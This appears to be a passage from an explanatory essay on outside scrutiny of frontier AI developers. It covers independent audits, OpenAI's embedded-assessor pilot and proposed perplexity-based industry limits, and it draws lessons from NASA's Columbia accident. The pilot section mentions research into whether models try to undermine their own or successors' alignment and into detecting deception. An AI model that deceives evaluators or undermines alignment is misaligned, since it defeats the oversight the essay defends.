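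Cotra expects three benefits. Developers would learn how their rivals handle the same problems, which they find hard to discuss privately for social and legal reasons. Independent scientists, who have less to gain from speed than employees do, could join the debate. Readers could judge the investigators, so a company would gain less from choosing a friendly investigator.

The dispute over Opus 4.6 supports Cotra's proposal. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, so if METR had published only its verdict, readers would have missed nearly everything it found wrong with the survey. Still, Cotra's employer produces the kind of investigation she recommends, and her proposal has practical limits. Evidence about biological weapons could help someone build one, and companies want to protect their methods. Even METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Cotra offers as a good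 example, left out the prompts its investigators used. A company that expects to publish every awkward result might also run fewer tests.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, under a law signed in July 2026. It is the first US state to do this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legal duty prevents a developer from ending outside scrutiny when the findings are unwelcome. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as the accountants in Moore and colleagues' experiment. Even a strict audit can end up checking only that a developer complies with a weak framework. Outsiders can partly correct for this by assessing the frameworks themselves, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues,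 2025) did with 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries.

### What OpenAI lets its assessors see

OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessors is a more ambitious attempt to give outsiders evidence before a verdict. In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the arrangements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower.

Two of the four groups have published detailed terms. Apollo Research will have six people spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what Transluce staff can see, including models'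 raw reasoning, safety case documents and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

These are advances because a system card gives outsiders none of this access. Assessors with safety case documents can look for untested assumptions (question 4), and they may be able to tell from transcripts of earlier test runs whether staff repeated only the tests that went badly (question 5).

But OpenAI keeps a lot of control. It approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, including those that staff use before launch. The unredacted findings do go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

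In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal chat. That is a serious gap for anyone trying to find out whether a deadline influenced a decision, because much of the evidence about Boeing came from e-mails and messages between employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of credible groups but thought the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge.

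Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of bias, but it still depends on OpenAI for access. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Its best protection is a promise to publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can also explain publicly what limited its work.

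Delayed publication could weaken even a frank report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give companies time to fix problems before disclosing them publicly. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if the company launches the model during that period, the public learns of the problem only after the decision to launch.

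### Limits that bind rivals

A developer would find it easier to act on a bad result if its rivals had to stop at the same point. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-four probability has a perplexity of 4, and lower scores are better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also includes OpenAI's own scores, although Pachocki recognised that publishing them would help competitors see where the company stood.

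Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as finding a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. This would give the whole industry a rule set in advance, and a numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "meaningful help".

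However, perplexity is hard to compare across models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objected that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, with a total error of 130. If the first divides the words into 130 tokens and the second into 200, their average errors per token are 1.0 and 0.65. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second model but not the first. Measuring the error per character would solve this, but developers would also have to use the same text and show that no model had trained on it.

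Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Any inspectors would need access to unreleased models.

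Congress could provide inspectors, but none of the three major proposals for a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models had become law by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Until then, a voluntary agreement might conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict supply. Large AI companies have called for an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and suggests how to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead. The suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to delay new models could also protect the leading companies' prices. An agreement on tests and safeguards, with no discussion of prices or customers, would be easier to defend than a general exemption.

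Some developers may also refuse to join. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* warned that it would be hard to get every frontier developer to agree. A partial agreement could still help. If four of the five developers in the earlier example cut their error rate from 10% to 2% and the fifth changed nothing, the chance of at least one harmful release would fall from 41% to 17%. The benefit would disappear if the fifth developer gained so many customers that the others abandoned the agreement.

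### Columbia and the reforms that faded

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted eroded O-rings before the Challenger accident. The board recorded that Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries, heard "echoes" of Challenger.

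The original design rules did not allow any debris to come off the critical parts of the tank. Yet on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that NASA replaced more than 300 tiles. Of the 79 flights with images, 65 showed foam loss. As the shuttles kept returning, staff came to treat the damage as a maintenance job and called foam strikes "in-family", meaning familiar and supposedly understood.

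In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam hit a booster after coming off the same part of the tank that would shed foam on Columbia's last flight. A group of image analysts wanted NASA to classify this as an anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier known foam loss from that part as an anomaly. This time they asked for a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after the next two flights.

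At the next flight's readiness review, engineers argued that foam had never endangered a shuttle in 112 flights, including three with known foam loss from this part of the tank. Only those three flights were relevant to the danger in question, and three safe returns are statistically compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 63% on each such flight.

The schedule had also become tight. NASA had promised to launch an important section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board accepted that the date had been realistic when NASA chose it, and that managers had expected to be able to move it. But NASA kept the date even as delays used up the spare time. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but many workers said there was, and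 the board believed the workers.

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint, which never caused another accident, and set up a safety office at headquarters. But the Rogers Commission had wanted that office to have "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency, and NASA left each space flight centre with its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. Over the decade before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power, and NASA handed some safety oversight to contractors. One member of the board that investigated Columbia said the problem "didn't get fixed last time", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*.

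The board wanted an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would not meet that standard, because OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. A developer could come closer by giving power over exceptions to people who have no responsibility for revenue or launch dates. It could also refuse to release the next model until it has resolved the warnings from the last one, which NASA failed to do in 2002.

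NASA's reforms didn't prevent the second shuttle disaster, but they may have prevented others during the 87 missions between the two. They weakened over years when nothing went badly wrong, budgets were falling and few outsiders were paying attention. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots at OpenAI will end within months. They can show how OpenAI behaves soon after a frightening year, but a permanent arrangement, such as the annual audits in Illinois, has a better chance of catching a developer that has gradually become less careful.
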